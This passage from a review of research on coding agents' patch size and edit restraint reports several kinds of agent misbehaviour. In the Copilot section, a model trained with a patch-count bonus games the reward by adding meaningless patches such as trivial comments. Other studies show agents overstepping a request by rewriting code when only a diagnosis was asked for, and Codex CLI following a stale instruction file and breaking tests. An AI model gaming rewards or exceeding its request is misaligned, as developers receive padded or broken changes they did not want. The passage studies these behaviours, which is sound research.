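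Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself and only 4% in debugging steps, so cleaning up after debugging would remove little of it. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend removing unneeded blocks from example patches before using them for supervised fine-tuning. The tests would then run once, during data preparation, instead of at every training step.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate small model to rewrite finished patches more concisely. Across four repair systems, it reduced the average patch from 242% larger than the developer's to 4% larger, and the systems solved between 0 and 42 more tasks than before. Other ways of shrinking the patches reduced the number of solved tasks by 49 to 217. This is good evidence that much of the extra material was unnecessary for passing the benchmark, but weaker evidence that all of it was useless, because deleting a useful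 test would not lower the score.

### When the right patch is no patch

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on issues that needed no code change. They took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developer's fix before giving each issue to an agent. Changes to tests, comments or documentation did not count as errors. The five models they tested made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the repository's latest commit contained the fix.

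The wording of the prompt had a large effect. The table gives the share of already fixed issues for which the agent correctly left the code alone:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

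With either of the last two prompts, Sonnet 4.6 recognised in about 80% of runs that the bug was already fixed. It left the code unchanged more often when the prompt presented this as an acceptable result. More reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning causes the habit of making unneeded changes, because nearly all the coding tasks used in it require a change, but they did not test this by training a model.

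The most successful prompt also made the agents more likely to leave faulty code unchanged. The researchers tested this on 150 issues where they had applied a weaker model's incorrect fix, so the code still needed work. Given the issue alone, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no change in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the prompt that allowed them to report that the issue was gone, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The prompt made the agents more reluctant to edit in general, but not much better at telling whether an edit was needed.

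The size of an empty patch therefore doesn't show whether it is correct. Every unchanged output in the CROCODIL experiments was a failure, but leaving the code unchanged would be the right result for an issue that was already fixed. An agent that never edited anything would get a perfect score on the fixed issues and solve none of the partly fixed ones, so a fair test needs both.

Both kinds of task could also be useful in training. Under a correctness-gated edit penalty, an empty patch would earn the highest reward when the code already works and nothing when it doesn't. This is a prediction from the formula that Gloaguen and colleagues did not try. The penalty would also have to ignore tests, because Sonnet 4.6 added a test for the issue in 69.2% of the runs in which it correctly left the code alone, compared with 41.4% of the runs in which it made needless changes.

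Whether an edit is appropriate also depends on what the user asked for. The guidelines in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) treat "why is this slow?" as a request for a diagnosis, so an agent that rewrites the function has overstepped even if the new version is short and faster. Agents can also go wrong by following instructions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), a project's outdated instruction file contradicted its working code. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote the code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions prevented all such rewrites. A penalty on edit size would not have shown the agent whether to trust the file or the code.

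### Rewards in GitHub's inline-editing model

GitHub's inline suggestion system must decide whether to suggest an edit almost every time a developer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that predicts the developer's next edits and can return several patches, one or none. During reinforcement learning, a language model grades each response from 0 to 1. A suggested edit earns a reward of 1 if its grade is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. If the model suggests nothing where the training example contains an edit, a separate grader judges whether holding back was reasonable, and a grade of 0.5 is enough to earn the reward. Where the example calls for no edit, any suggestion earns 0. The model's developers report that accepting more restraint in ambiguous cases produced models that did better with real users.

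They also tried rewarding larger responses, the reverse of an edit penalty, so that the model would suggest related edits together and the editor could show the later ones without delay. In one version, a response with a quality grade of at least 0.7 gained 0.1 if it had two patches and 0.2 if it had three or more. A response with a single patch lost 0.1 regardless of its quality.

The median number of patches rose only from 1.33 to 1.41, and the model learned to add meaningless ones, such as trivial comments. In an offline test on recorded editing sessions, a language-model judge accepted a median of 30.7% of suggestions from models trained with the bonus and 34.4% from models trained without it. But the judge also rejected slightly fewer suggestions from the models trained with the bonus (21.6% against 23.0%). The developers removed the bonus and let the grader and the training data determine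 the number of patches.

The developers also compared ways of penalising badly formed patches. They had 17 rules for a well-formed patch and divided violations into critical errors and inefficiencies, such as deleting a line and adding it back. Models penalised only for critical errors generally completed code more accurately than models penalised for both, and made critical errors about as often. The developers suggest that a patch with no effect may help the model consider possible places to edit, much as a chain of thought does. If so, penalising every patch that looks inefficient would discourage some useful steps.

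Both comparisons are only suggestive. The first compared nine models trained with the bonus to nine trained without it, and the second used twelve selected checkpoints. The models in each comparison also differed in other ways, and the developers make no statistical claims about either. The trivial comments are more convincing evidence than the score differences because they are a direct example of reward hacking.

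When the developers later removed a separate code-completion model and relied on the new one alone, users accepted 22.45% fewer suggestions and kept 18.99% fewer of the suggested characters after 30 seconds. The developers suspected that some completions stopped too early, so they added longer training examples and a grader that rejected incomplete code. The average patch grew from 38 to 59 inserted characters. With several later versions, users still kept significantly less text, so short completions were at most part of the problem.
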